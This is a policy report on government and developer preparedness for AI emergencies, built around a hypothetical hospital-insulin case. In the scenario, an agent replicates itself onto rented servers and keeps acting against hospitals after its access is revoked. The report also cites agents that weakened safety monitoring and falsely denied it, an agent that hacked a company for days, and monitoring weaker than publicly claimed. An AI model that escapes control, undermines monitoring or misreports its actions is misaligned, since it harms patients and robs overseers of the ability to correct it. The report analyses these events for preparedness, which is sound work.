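| Unknown | How many copies are running, and whether an intruder is involved | Whether the list of 40 rented servers is complete |
| Could get worse | Some customers let Porter manage their servers | Names of those customers, with hospitals first |
| Options | Switching off the model would cut off ambulance dispatchers | Dispatchers need two hours to change to manual work |
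| Request | A contact at the cloud provider who can stop servers | An order to stop the servers on the list |
| Next update | 8.15 a.m., from a named person on a given number | 1 p.m., or at once if ambulance dispatch is affected |

Including the row on what could get worse would give hospitals a few hours to revoke Porter's access to their servers. However, this row is the easiest to leave out, because nothing in it has happened yet.

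A company should also say how it reached any reassuring conclusion. "We found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records" could mean that engineers checked complete logs and found nothing, or that nobody kept logs that would have recorded the access. A duty officer who receives such a statement should ask which is true.

Follow-up reports correct earlier statements, narrow the estimates of harm and eventually explain the cause. Under the EU's Code, a developer updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. That timetable suits an investigation, but during an emergency, updates should come at fixed times, hourly at first, even when there is nothing new. Otherwise, officials can't tell whether silence means the situation hasn't worsened.

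Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. Larkfield should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before undoing the update, and mention this in its first notice. Giving that notice early lets the company start repairs sooner.

The protocol should also require the recipient to give developers one phone number that somebody answers at all hours, and to acknowledge each notification within, say, 15 minutes. If no acknowledgement comes, the developer calls the next number on the list. This rule would cost very little, and it would have prevented OpenAI's email from going unread for 36 hours.

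Recipients also have to know that a warning is genuine. An urgent message telling a hospital to revoke an agent's access looks a lot like attempted fraud. Business Quarter cites a survey of 1,000 British adults for Exclaimer, in which 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer sells email products, but it sensibly advises agreeing on trusted channels in advance and giving people an independent way to check a warning. For example, a hospital could call back on a number it already has.

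### Confidentiality, legal privilege and liability

Larkfield's lawyers will worry that a notice could reveal trade secrets, breach contracts with customers or help people sue the company. If the company doesn't settle these questions beforehand, debating them can use up the first hours of an emergency.

Confidentiality is the easiest problem to deal with. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, and the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets. Customers' data is harder to share, because Larkfield's contracts may forbid it to name the hospitals affected. A standard contract clause could let the company name them to a designated authority in an emergency.

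Legal privilege lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers out of court, but it generally doesn't cover the underlying facts. For example, a lawyer's memo on whether Larkfield was negligent is privileged, but the time at which Porter cancelled an order isn't. Companies often have lawyers commission the technical investigation in the hope that privilege will cover it, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on the bank's data breach to customers who were suing it.

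Giving a privileged document to the government can also end the privilege. The practical solution is to keep a factual log that engineers can share immediately, separate from the legal analysis, which stays with the lawyers.

Liability rules have to encourage reporting without excusing the harm. Under the EU's Code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. International aviation rules, which Gomez and colleagues cite, go further by having investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. This probably works best where nobody has been hurt, because the families of 60 dead patients would reasonably expect somebody to be held responsible.

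Under Australia's plans, penalties for late notice would encourage a company to report an incident, but the proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would discourage it, since its own report could start a criminal investigation. One compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using a company's first notice as evidence against it if the notice was prompt, while letting them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

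The United States has a voluntary reporting channel that addresses some of these worries. CISA, the US cyber agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook gives companies a checklist for reporting attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and explains how the agency will use and share the information. Companies can mark information with a colour code that limits who may see it.

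The playbook creates no new duties. It relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits over properly shared threat information, exempts that information from public records requests and preserves legal privilege. The law has an expiry date and lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025. A company's lawyers therefore need to know whether it is in force when the company shares information.

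This channel would have suited the Medicare breach better than the start of the Porter case, because an agent that breaks into a server leaves the kind of technical traces that cyber agencies exchange. An agent that wrongly classifies insulin as surplus hasn't attacked anything, so it isn't clear that the legal protections would cover a report about it. An AI emergency protocol needs similar protections for reports of malfunctions.

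### How far to rely on the developer's account

OpenAI has been fairly open about its agents' misbehaviour. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is more than any law required, and other developers and governments can learn from the cases.

The list is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen, because it contains only those OpenAI detected and chose to publish. Nobody outside the company can tell what share of cases it detected. If it detected half, there were at least 38, and if it detected a tenth, there were at least 190.

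OpenAI has also been slow to notice some incidents. In July it announced that a combination of its models had attacked the technology company Hugging Face during an internal test (SBS News, *'Literally terrifying'*). People familiar with the investigation told the press that the agent had spent days hacking, and that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). If they are right, even an honest developer in OpenAI's position could not have reported the attack while it was under way.

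The agents themselves may give false accounts. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Larkfield's engineers should therefore check the cloud provider's records before accepting Porter's statement that it has stopped its copies.

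The best public test of a developer's account is a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend, was low. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, and its best guess was that the claim was correct.

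METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that gets weaker as models improve. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one review of one company, but it suggests that a government that reads only what developers publish may overestimate how quickly those developers would notice an incident.

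How much officials should rely on the developer depends on what it is telling them. They can usually act on bad news at once, since a company has little reason to invent a loss of control over its own product. They should be more careful with good news, such as "the copies have stopped", and ask for a second source before standing down responders. Technical explanations fall in between, because the developer understands its model best but may favour a cause that limits its liability.

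### Independent checks and what they cost

Independent testing gives officials some knowledge of a model before an incident. If Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Larkfield's model, the institute's staff could judge on Friday whether the company's explanation was plausible. But testing requires scarce experts, may delay releases, and can miss behaviour that appears only in real use.

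Access to frontier models is also uncertain. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining them, and that the British institute has only recently resumed its tests. Britain is seeking its own legal powers, but Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that these would give the government very broad discretion to inspect companies anywhere in the world.

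Whistleblower channels can reveal what a company knows but hasn't reported. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach four weeks before the company told anyone in Australia. There is no sign that an employee wanted to report it sooner, but a protected route to a government office would have allowed it. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The Commons committee considers Britain's whistleblower protection inadequate.

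The burden falls mostly on the office that receives the reports. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and some will contain trade secrets, so the office needs staff who can assess technical claims and keep the reports confidential. During an emergency it also has to pass a credible report to the duty officer within minutes, which few complaints offices are set up to do.

Contracts can also provide access to information. A health service that buys Porter could require Larkfield to keep detailed logs, hand them over within an hour of an incident and let an outside auditor examine them. Larkfield would probably charge more for this, and a single hospital may have too little bargaining power to insist, so a national buyer should negotiate the terms. Contracts protect only customers, however. An internal OpenAI agent targeted Services Australia's portal, and a purchasing agreement might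 well not have covered that.

PM&C also recommends closer ties with AI companies, including secondments and staff exchanges. Officials who have worked inside a developer would know whom to call and which questions to ask. But they might be less willing to doubt former colleagues, or might hope for a job at the company, so they shouldn't be the only ones checking its statements.

Organisations harmed by an agent can check part of what happened on their own systems. Services Australia's staff took only two working days to confirm the flaw once they started. But finding out what an agent did through such a flaw requires records from the time of the breach, which was 83 days old when OpenAI's email arrived. An agency that deletes its server logs after 30 days would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent had read.

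## Assigning roles, command and legal powers

Once the government knows about an AI incident, someone must take charge of the response and have the legal power to carry it out. Britain has long-standing arrangements for floods and power cuts. For AI, the government reorganised the responsible departments in July 2026 and is still seeking new powers through Parliament.

### How Britain commands an emergency

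A coordinating group of police, fire, ambulance, council and health officials, often chaired by a senior police officer, handles most emergencies locally. Central government gets involved only when an event is too large or complex for the group.

The lead department then runs the national response. The UK government kept this arrangement after the Covid-19 Inquiry because the department that deals with a sector every day has the best contacts, expertise and tools. The Cabinet Office now co-leads on "whole-system" risks, such as a national power cut, but the lead department keeps its critical role. The government feared that duplicating the work at the centre would leave people unsure whom to contact.

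If several ministries have to act together, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The lead department's minister often chairs it, and the prime minister usually does in the gravest cases. COBR sets priorities and settles disputes, but it has no legal powers of its own, so each minister then uses their own department's powers. A COBR decision to stop Porter's copies would therefore achieve nothing unless a minister could lawfully order the shutdown or persuade the cloud provider to carry it out.

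### Who would lead on AI

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was the obvious choice to lead the UK's response to an AI emergency, because it ran AI policy and kept the government's AI risk register. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then abolished it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the department's other work went elsewhere.

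In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reports that the business department took over AI adoption and preparedness, and the culture department (DCMS) took over the government's AI incubator. He doubts that the AI minister oversees much of this day to day, and warns that Burnham may have spread AI policy "so thinly that no one is able to grasp it".

Muncaster reports that DCMS will join the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute in the work on AI agent incidents that the government announced in October. The security minister leads a wider programme against cyberattacks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised Parliament a specialist capability to respond to major incidents of this kind. But a joint project to develop a response doesn't settle who would command it, and in the Porter case at least four bodies would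 have a claim to command.

| Possible lead | Reason to choose it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | The victims are patients, and it can ration insulin | It knows little about AI models and has no authority over Larkfield |
| National Cyber Security Centre | It handles serious computer incidents all year | There may be no intruder, and an agency can't settle disputes between ministers |
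| DCMS | It has the cyber minister and responsibility for telecoms | The AI Security Institute is in another department |
| Cabinet Office | It has the AI Security Institute and runs COBR | It also promotes AI adoption in the civil service |

A sensible solution would be to divide the work between treating the harm and stopping its cause. The health department would look after patients, as it would if any other fault disabled hospital computers. A Cabinet Office team built around the AI Security Institute would deal with Larkfield, the cloud provider and the copies.

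The two teams will sometimes disagree. The health department may want to keep the model on for ambulance dispatchers while the AI team wants to switch it off, so one named minister in COBR has to decide. Because the Cabinet Office also wants AI to succeed, that minister should hear the institute's advice directly and keep a record of it.

### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is Britain's general law on emergencies. Part 1 requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess risks and make plans, and requires utilities and transport operators to cooperate with them. Frontier developers and cloud providers are on neither list. Ministers can add organisations through secondary legislation, so they could give Larkfield a duty to cooperate without a new Act.

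The second part lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws. The King makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can do so alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Here are the main tests, with the facts of the Porter case on Friday morning.

| Legal test | Porter case |
|---|---|
| An event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security | Met, because loss of life and disruption to health services both count as damage to human welfare |
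| The emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen | Met, because sixty hospitals are already short of insulin |
| The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it | Probably met only if a company won't act without an order |
| The need is urgent | Met, because the hospital lockout is hours away |
| The measures are appropriate and proportionate | Easy to show for 40 rented servers, harder for a model that ambulance dispatchers need |

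Ministers don't have to know whether a bad update or an intruder caused the shortage, because the human welfare test doesn't depend on the cause.

Emergency regulations can requisition property and do almost anything else an Act of Parliament can. But they can't amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses don't approve them within seven days of ministers presenting them to Parliament. People affected can challenge them in court.

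No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. In an AI emergency, officials would have to draft an order to an AI company within hours, with no precedent to copy. The Cabinet Office could save much of that time by preparing a draft now, with blanks for the company, the servers and the duration.

Legal powers are harder to use when an AI system is running abroad. A British regulation can bind a company's staff and property in Britain, but it can't make engineers in another country stop a server there. If copies of the system are running in Virginia, British ministers need the provider's cooperation or the American government's help.

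### The case for new powers

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK isn't ready for an AI emergency. According to Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, its report concludes that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relies on voluntary commitments that are "imperfect and fragile". The Centre asked for emergency powers to:

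- obtain information from AI companies
- direct what the companies do
- restrict access to their models

It also wanted companies to report serious incidents, and the government to rehearse its response with those companies. Its framework, which follows Britain's approach to biological security, aims to anticipate, prevent, prepare for and respond to threats.

Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers in a crisis might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". He expects more dangerous models to be in wider use than he would like, and asks how a government should prepare. His 34 proposals largely leave the design of AI models alone, an approach that TIME suggests might appeal to countries that want to avoid a dispute with Washington over regulation.

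Emergency regulations could probably require a company operating in Britain to hand over its logs or block British users, so the claim that Britain lacks the powers is too strong if it means that no law could ever apply. The Centre's argument is more persuasive about speed and preparation. Ministers can't use emergency regulations outside an emergency to make Larkfield keep a list of the hospitals whose servers Porter manages. They also can't rely on a company to carry out an order within an hour if it has never built or tested the means to do so.

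*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) sets out a more detailed version of the power to obtain information. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about the model's risks. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, so officials wouldn't need to wait for injuries. A government agency could then coordinate emergency containment, run extensive tests on the model, and get some access to its internal workings to find the cause. A developer could reduce its number of incidents by making vaguer claims, so the agency would have to reject cases too vague to test.

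### What Parliament has done since

The government has pursued powers over AI mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would let a minister direct regulated organisations, such as hospitals and utilities, to protect their systems when a cyber threat endangers national security.

In *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the Labour MP proposed "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". The word "operational" seems to cover accidents as well as attacks. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported the plan and that the government had not endorsed it. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*.

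The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use it, or build another, elsewhere.

The Porter case partly supports this objection. If ministers blocked British access to Larkfield's model, ambulance dispatchers would lose it at once, while the copies on American servers could keep using it and attacking hospital systems. But a power to order the shutdown of specific servers would help if the copies were running in a British data centre. The government's argument is a good reason not to rely on a single national switch, but a weaker reason to have no shutdown powers at all.

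In October the government tabled its own clause, which would create the worldwide inspection power that Smith criticises. It would also let the government test companies' systems or make companies test them, with sanctions for those that refuse. The table compares the Centre's requests with the position in early December 2026.

| The Centre's request | Position |
|---|---|
| Obtain information | The October clause would help, but the bill isn't law yet |
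| Direct a company's actions | The bill would allow some directions on national security grounds, which might not cover an accidental fault |
| Restrict access to a model | The government has rejected a kill switch |
| Require reports of serious incidents | The government has promised amendments, with details to follow |

### Overreach, mistakes and cost

Smith objects that the October clause reaches too far and that Parliament had little time to examine it. If an energy company built a service on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill. This could apply even to developers of open-weight models, who may not know who uses their models and can't withdraw them. An order should therefore require only what the developer can do.

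She also fears that companies will hold back their products. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Such decisions harm a country that depends on foreign models, but the figures don't show how many more an emergency power would cause. An approval required for every release is more likely to make a company avoid Britain than a power that ministers might use once in ten years.

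A mistaken shutdown could also kill people. In the Porter case, ambulance dispatchers need two hours to switch to working manually, so an immediate order might delay help for patients unaffected by the insulin shortage. A minister could abuse the power, for example by shutting down a chatbot that embarrassed the government just before an election. And if data centres had to build remote shutdown systems, intruders might try to use them.

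Sobel's proposal contains some safeguards. TechRound reports that operators would receive notice wherever possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court. They would also take part in emergency exercises, and would need monitoring and mitigation measures in place before restarting. A court hearing can't help a patient whose ambulance has already failed to arrive, so ministers' decisions also need to be checked beforehand or soon afterwards.

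Britain's surveillance law offers a model for ordering an AI shutdown. A minister who wants to intercept someone's communications normally needs a judicial commissioner's approval. In an urgent case the minister can act first, and the commissioner reviews the decision within three working days. For an AI shutdown, the review should come within 24 hours, because the whole lockout in the Porter case lasted only three days. The order should name the narrowest measure likely to work and expire after a day unless the commissioner renews it. Compensating companies that had done nothing wrong would give the Treasury a reason to question weak cases, but it might also make ministers too slow to act when a shutdown is justified.

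### How other countries assign the job

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US federal government would handle loss of control, theft of a model's weights, and a model that helps people make biological weapons. It recommended a dedicated AI emergency unit, formal plans with triggers, a clearer division of responsibility between agencies, and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at the developer don't know which official to call.

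The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly built on existing cyber arrangements. It called on CISA to add AI to its incident playbooks. The Future Society says the federal government still has no plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

American cyber policy offers a useful way to divide command. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security leads the effort to help victims, and the intelligence agencies have a separate supporting role. An AI plan could similarly make one agency responsible for stopping the system and another for repairing the damage.

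American legal powers have proved less stable. President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But the United States has jurisdiction over many of the leading developers and cloud providers, an advantage that Britain cannot gain by passing laws.

China has the most developed written framework of the four countries compared here. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of every emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery phases. Zhang and colleagues explain that guidelines issued by a national standards committee in September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI and list ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Providers of many public AI services must also register their models and pass a security assessment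 before release, so regulators already know whom to contact.

Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations for catastrophes underdeveloped, because most measures deal with harmful content and ordinary security. The assessments also check whether a model upholds "core socialist values". Critics of emergency powers can fairly cite this as an example of the same controls serving both safety and political ends.

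Australia's crisis framework assigns a lead minister and agency to each listed hazard, but AI's place in it is not yet settled. In the Medicare case, the agency that received OpenAI's email knew how to check a software flaw, but the news was slow to reach the prime minister's office. The regulator Australia now plans could make companies report sooner, but it wouldn't by itself give officials someone to take command.

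### Whether AI needs its own plan

A government could write a separate plan for AI emergencies or handle them under its general or cyber plan. The main advantage of the cyber plan is that responders get regular practice. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, notes that the National Cyber Security Centre counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in its 2025 annual review, or about four a week. An AI emergency team might wait years for its first real case, and its staff could forget the plan or leave before then.

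A separate plan could allow for the speed of AI agents, which the Cabinet Office has warned about. It could also help officials recognise a new kind of incident, which Australia's cyber procedures failed to do in the Medicare case. In the Porter case, an official who follows a cyber plan may spend the morning looking for an intruder when there isn't one.

Nobody knows the cause of an incident when the first call comes in. With separate AI and cyber plans, a hospital pharmacist or duty officer would have to guess which one to use, and a wrong guess would delay the response. A single emergency number and chain of command is better, with an AI annex that officials open as soon as certain facts appear, such as an agent continuing to act after staff have revoked its access. The annex would list the AI team, contacts at developers and cloud providers, and the available legal orders.

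The annex can also cover cases where AI makes another emergency worse. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that a centre at the Alan Turing Institute wants an AI-specific strategy for false material that spreads after events such as terrorist attacks. The police would already be in command after an attack, so a second command for AI would get in their way. They would benefit more from specialists who could quickly tell them whether a video was fake.

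### Command inside the developer

A developer needs a chain of command too. Many software companies use a version of the incident command system, which American firefighters developed after the 1970 California wildfires. One person, the incident commander, makes the decisions, while others lead the technical work, talk to customers and deal with the government. The commander doesn't have to be the most senior person present. A chief executive who joins the incident call should either follow the commander's decisions or openly take over, because engineers who receive orders from two people may carry out both.

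The commander must have written authority to withdraw a model without waiting for the board. If Larkfield earns £4.4 billion a year from its model, a complete shutdown would cost about £500,000 an hour in lost revenue, or £1 million for two hours. A night-shift manager who fears being blamed for that loss may wait for permission. Larkfield could let the commander undo an update or suspend an agent at any time and, after warning emergency services, withdraw the whole model for up to four hours. A longer shutdown would need approval from the chief executive or a named deputy. The company should also promise not to punish a commander who withdraws a model in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

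Governments and cloud providers need a phone number that reaches this commander at any hour. A press office or general security inbox isn't enough, because the person who answers must be able to act. Officials could test the number a few times a year with an unannounced call at three in the morning and record how long it takes to reach someone with authority.

Developers' published safety policies cover only part of this. Mengesha finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain clear triggers for stronger safeguards and name who decides whether to hold back a model. But he argues that they rely on these preventive measures working. They have no explicit triggers or response plans for several kinds of failure, including a model that copies itself out of the company's control but can't improve itself. He warns that in a crisis, the organisations involved may be discussing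 their responses with each other for the first time.

He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans for the same set of scenarios. The body that runs it would look for gaps and conflicts. For example, Larkfield's plan might rely on the cloud provider being able to stop a customer's servers within an hour, while the provider's plan might require a court order. The details could stay confidential so that attackers couldn't study them.

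Companies may resist, because a precise plan limits their freedom and costs money to maintain. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with advantages such as access to public contracts, and making companies forfeit a bond if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. But a company could protect its bond by choosing a trigger that will almost never be met, so the registry would need to set minimum triggers. Simply comparing the plans would cost less and would already reveal many of the conflicts.

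### Roles in the Porter case

The table assigns each of six decisions to one decision-maker, because shared authority causes delay when people disagree. The people consulted give advice before the decision, but if they don't answer within 15 minutes, the decision-maker goes ahead without them. People who are only told of the decision can't delay it.

Unless British ministers make emergency regulations, they can only ask companies to stop the servers or switch off the model, and the companies decide whether to do so. If Larkfield or the cloud provider refused, the minister chairing COBR would have to choose between making regulations and asking the US government for help.

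| Decision | Decides | Acts | Consulted | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the update and suspend Porter | Larkfield's incident commander | Larkfield's engineers, after saving the logs | Larkfield's head of safety | Cabinet Office duty officer, AI Security Institute, hospitals and wholesalers |
| Declare an AI emergency and call COBR | Cabinet Office minister, or the duty director if the minister is out of reach | Cabinet Office crisis staff | Health department, AI Security Institute, Larkfield | Devolved, Irish and Dutch governments |
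| Stop the copies on rented servers | Cloud provider's duty manager | Provider's engineers, after saving evidence | Larkfield, AI Security Institute | COBR, National Cyber Security Centre, American authorities |
| Ration insulin | Health secretary | Hospitals and medicine wholesalers | Senior pharmacists, devolved governments | COBR, patients and the public |
| Switch off the model for everyone | Larkfield's chief executive, or the incident commander within agreed limits | Larkfield's engineers, once dispatchers have changed to manual work | Ambulance services, COBR, AI Security Institute | All customers, other governments |
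| Reconnect Porter to a hospital | The hospital's chief executive | Hospital computer staff and Larkfield | AI Security Institute, which checks that the copies have stopped | COBR, health department, regulators |

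## Containing the harm and restoring services

Whoever leads the response must choose how to stop the harm, and almost every option takes a service away from somebody. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early, detailed list of what a developer can do to a model it hosts. They wanted developers to be able to restrict a model quickly for some users or some functions, because a company that can only shut the whole model down will hesitate to do so.

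The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project that writes security guidance, recommends many of the same measures. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) mainly concerns attacks on AI systems. Its example of a "rogue" agent closes a curtain when somebody says "thanks", so a planner has to adapt the framework to emergencies like the Porter case.

### From a warning to full withdrawal

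The table lists measures from mildest to most severe. The times are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Minutes | Some customers stop work needlessly, and others miss the message | Incident commander |
| Limit use, for example to ten orders an hour | Minutes | Useful work slows down too | Incident commander |
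| Remove a function, such as cancelling orders | Minutes with a ready-made switch, weeks if the model needs retraining | Staff do the task by hand | Incident commander |
| Restrict customers, by blocking some or admitting only approved ones | Minutes for known accounts, hours to check everyone | Innocent customers may lose the service | Incident commander, with legal advice on contracts |
| Return to an earlier version | About an hour | Old faults come back, and customers' own software may break | Incident commander, once engineers have checked the old version |
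| Withdraw the model | Minutes, plus time for critical users to prepare | Everyone loses the service | Chief executive, or the commander for a few hours |

CoSAI likewise makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. Engineers carry out the decision, and lawyers give advice.

The least disruptive measures work best early. On Thursday night, Larkfield could have removed Porter's ability to cancel orders, and pharmacists would have lost very little. Nobody was watching, so this would have required an automatic cut-off. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a model goes offline for all but a few essential users once customers mark more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory. Larkfield could similarly have suspended Porter's cancellations once they reached three times the normal rate.

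By Friday morning the mild measures are no longer enough. Suspending accounts hasn't stopped the copies, which use other customers' access keys. Returning to Wednesday's version would repair Porter for ordinary customers, but nobody knows whether it would stop the copies, which run on servers that Larkfield doesn't manage.

Responders should start with the narrowest measure on the list that is likely to work, and prepare the next one while they wait for the result. Working through the list from the top would lose time whenever a measure failed.

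More people should have the authority to take steps that cause little disruption than steps that cause a lot. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to pause it. Any engineer on Larkfield's night shift could have similar authority to suspend a single function, since a mistake would create a few hours of manual work.

### Withdrawing a service that people depend on

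Developers have withdrawn AI systems before. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. Few customers had built anything on either system, but O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more services came to depend on them.

In a more recent withdrawal, Anthropic cut off all users from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June that barred foreign nationals from both models. The government was worried about misuse because researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality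 in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that same night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

A company can therefore withdraw a major model within hours, but it can use a narrower measure only if it knows enough about its customers. Similarly, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Larkfield would benefit more from knowing which customers run emergency services.

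The case is weaker evidence about how hard it is to withdraw a model that people depend on. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had released the model only three days earlier, and its older models stayed available. A hospital that has relied on Porter for a year would find it much harder to go back to working without it.

For Porter, officials can compare the expected deaths per hour under each choice. The lockout eventually kills 60 people in 72 hours, or about 0.8 an hour. Suppose that officials forecast this rate correctly at noon on Friday and also estimate that:

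- if dispatchers lose the model without warning, 3 patients an hour will die during the two hours they need to change to manual work
- slower manual dispatch will then cost 0.2 lives an hour
- with the model off, the copies can't lock any more systems, so hospitals recover faster and the lockout's toll falls to 0.3 an hour

| Choice at noon | Deaths per hour until 2 p.m. | Deaths per hour afterwards | Total over 24 hours |
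|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| Switch it off at once | 3.3 | 0.5 | 17.6 |
| Warn dispatchers and switch it off at 2 p.m. | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12.6 |
| Switch it off at 2 p.m. for everyone except dispatchers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.2 |

Switching the model off at once causes five extra deaths in the first two hours and then prevents 0.3 deaths an hour, so it does more harm than good until nearly seven on Saturday morning. If the cloud provider could find and stop every copy before then, leaving the model on would have been better than switching it off without warning.

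The last choice saves the most lives but needs the most preparation. Larkfield would need a list of critical customers and a safe way to issue them new keys, because the copies may hold some of the old ones. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company decides not to keep approved customers connected because attackers could break into their accounts.

A shutdown might also fail to help. The toll would then be 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 an hour, which is worse than the 0.8 from leaving the model on. If q is the probability that the shutdown works, the expected toll after 2 p.m. is 1.0 − 0.5q an hour, which is below 0.8 only if q is above 40%.

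Based on these figures, a reasonable plan at noon would be for dispatchers to start changing to manual work, which they can easily reverse, while the cloud provider stops the 40 servers on Larkfield's list. If systems are still locking at 2 p.m., Larkfield would switch off the model.

The calculation ignores injuries, money and everyone else who relies on the model, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. It also treats all deaths alike. Some people would object to endangering ambulance patients, who aren't affected by the fault, to save hospital patients. But choosing to leave the model on also leads to deaths, and with an explicit estimate officials can at least see which number they most need to check.

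Contracts can make a developer reluctant to shut a system down even when the comparison favours it. If Larkfield has promised customers that Porter will be available 99.9% of the time, a three-day withdrawal breaks that promise. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contract exceptions for emergencies, so that a company doesn't feel pressed to restore a dangerous model. They also want refund terms settled before a model's release.

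### What cloud providers and customers must do themselves

Only the cloud provider can stop the copies without affecting Larkfield's other customers. It needs a duty manager who can verify an urgent request, terms of service that allow a suspension, and a way to look for related servers that aren't on the list. It could also stop a hospital's server by mistake. Disconnecting a suspicious server is therefore better than deleting it, because the provider can reconnect it within minutes.

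A developer may also sell its model through several cloud providers, and each of them has to take part in withdrawing it. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own services and was due to return later on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

CoSAI divides responsibility between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. Providers are responsible for the model's reliability and built-in safeguards. User organisations control what the system may do in their own setting and have to detect incidents there. A hospital can therefore revoke Porter's access without waiting for Larkfield or the government.

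Some American banks have taken this kind of step without waiting for an emergency. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that they are blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts, even when customers have given the agents their login details. The banks are also exploring controlled access. Blocking is easier for them than for a hospital that lets Porter manage its servers. That hospital needs at least one administrator's account that Porter can't change, and staff who know how to use it.

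Users also need something to fall back on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an earlier model, ordinary software or people, and want developers to agree on the fallback with safety-critical customers in advance. For a hospital pharmacy, it could be a printed stock list, the wholesaler's phone number and enough insulin for a few extra days. Pharmacists who haven't placed an order by hand for two years will be slow, so the hospital could work without Porter for one night every three months. This takes staff time, but it also shows whether the stock list is up to date.

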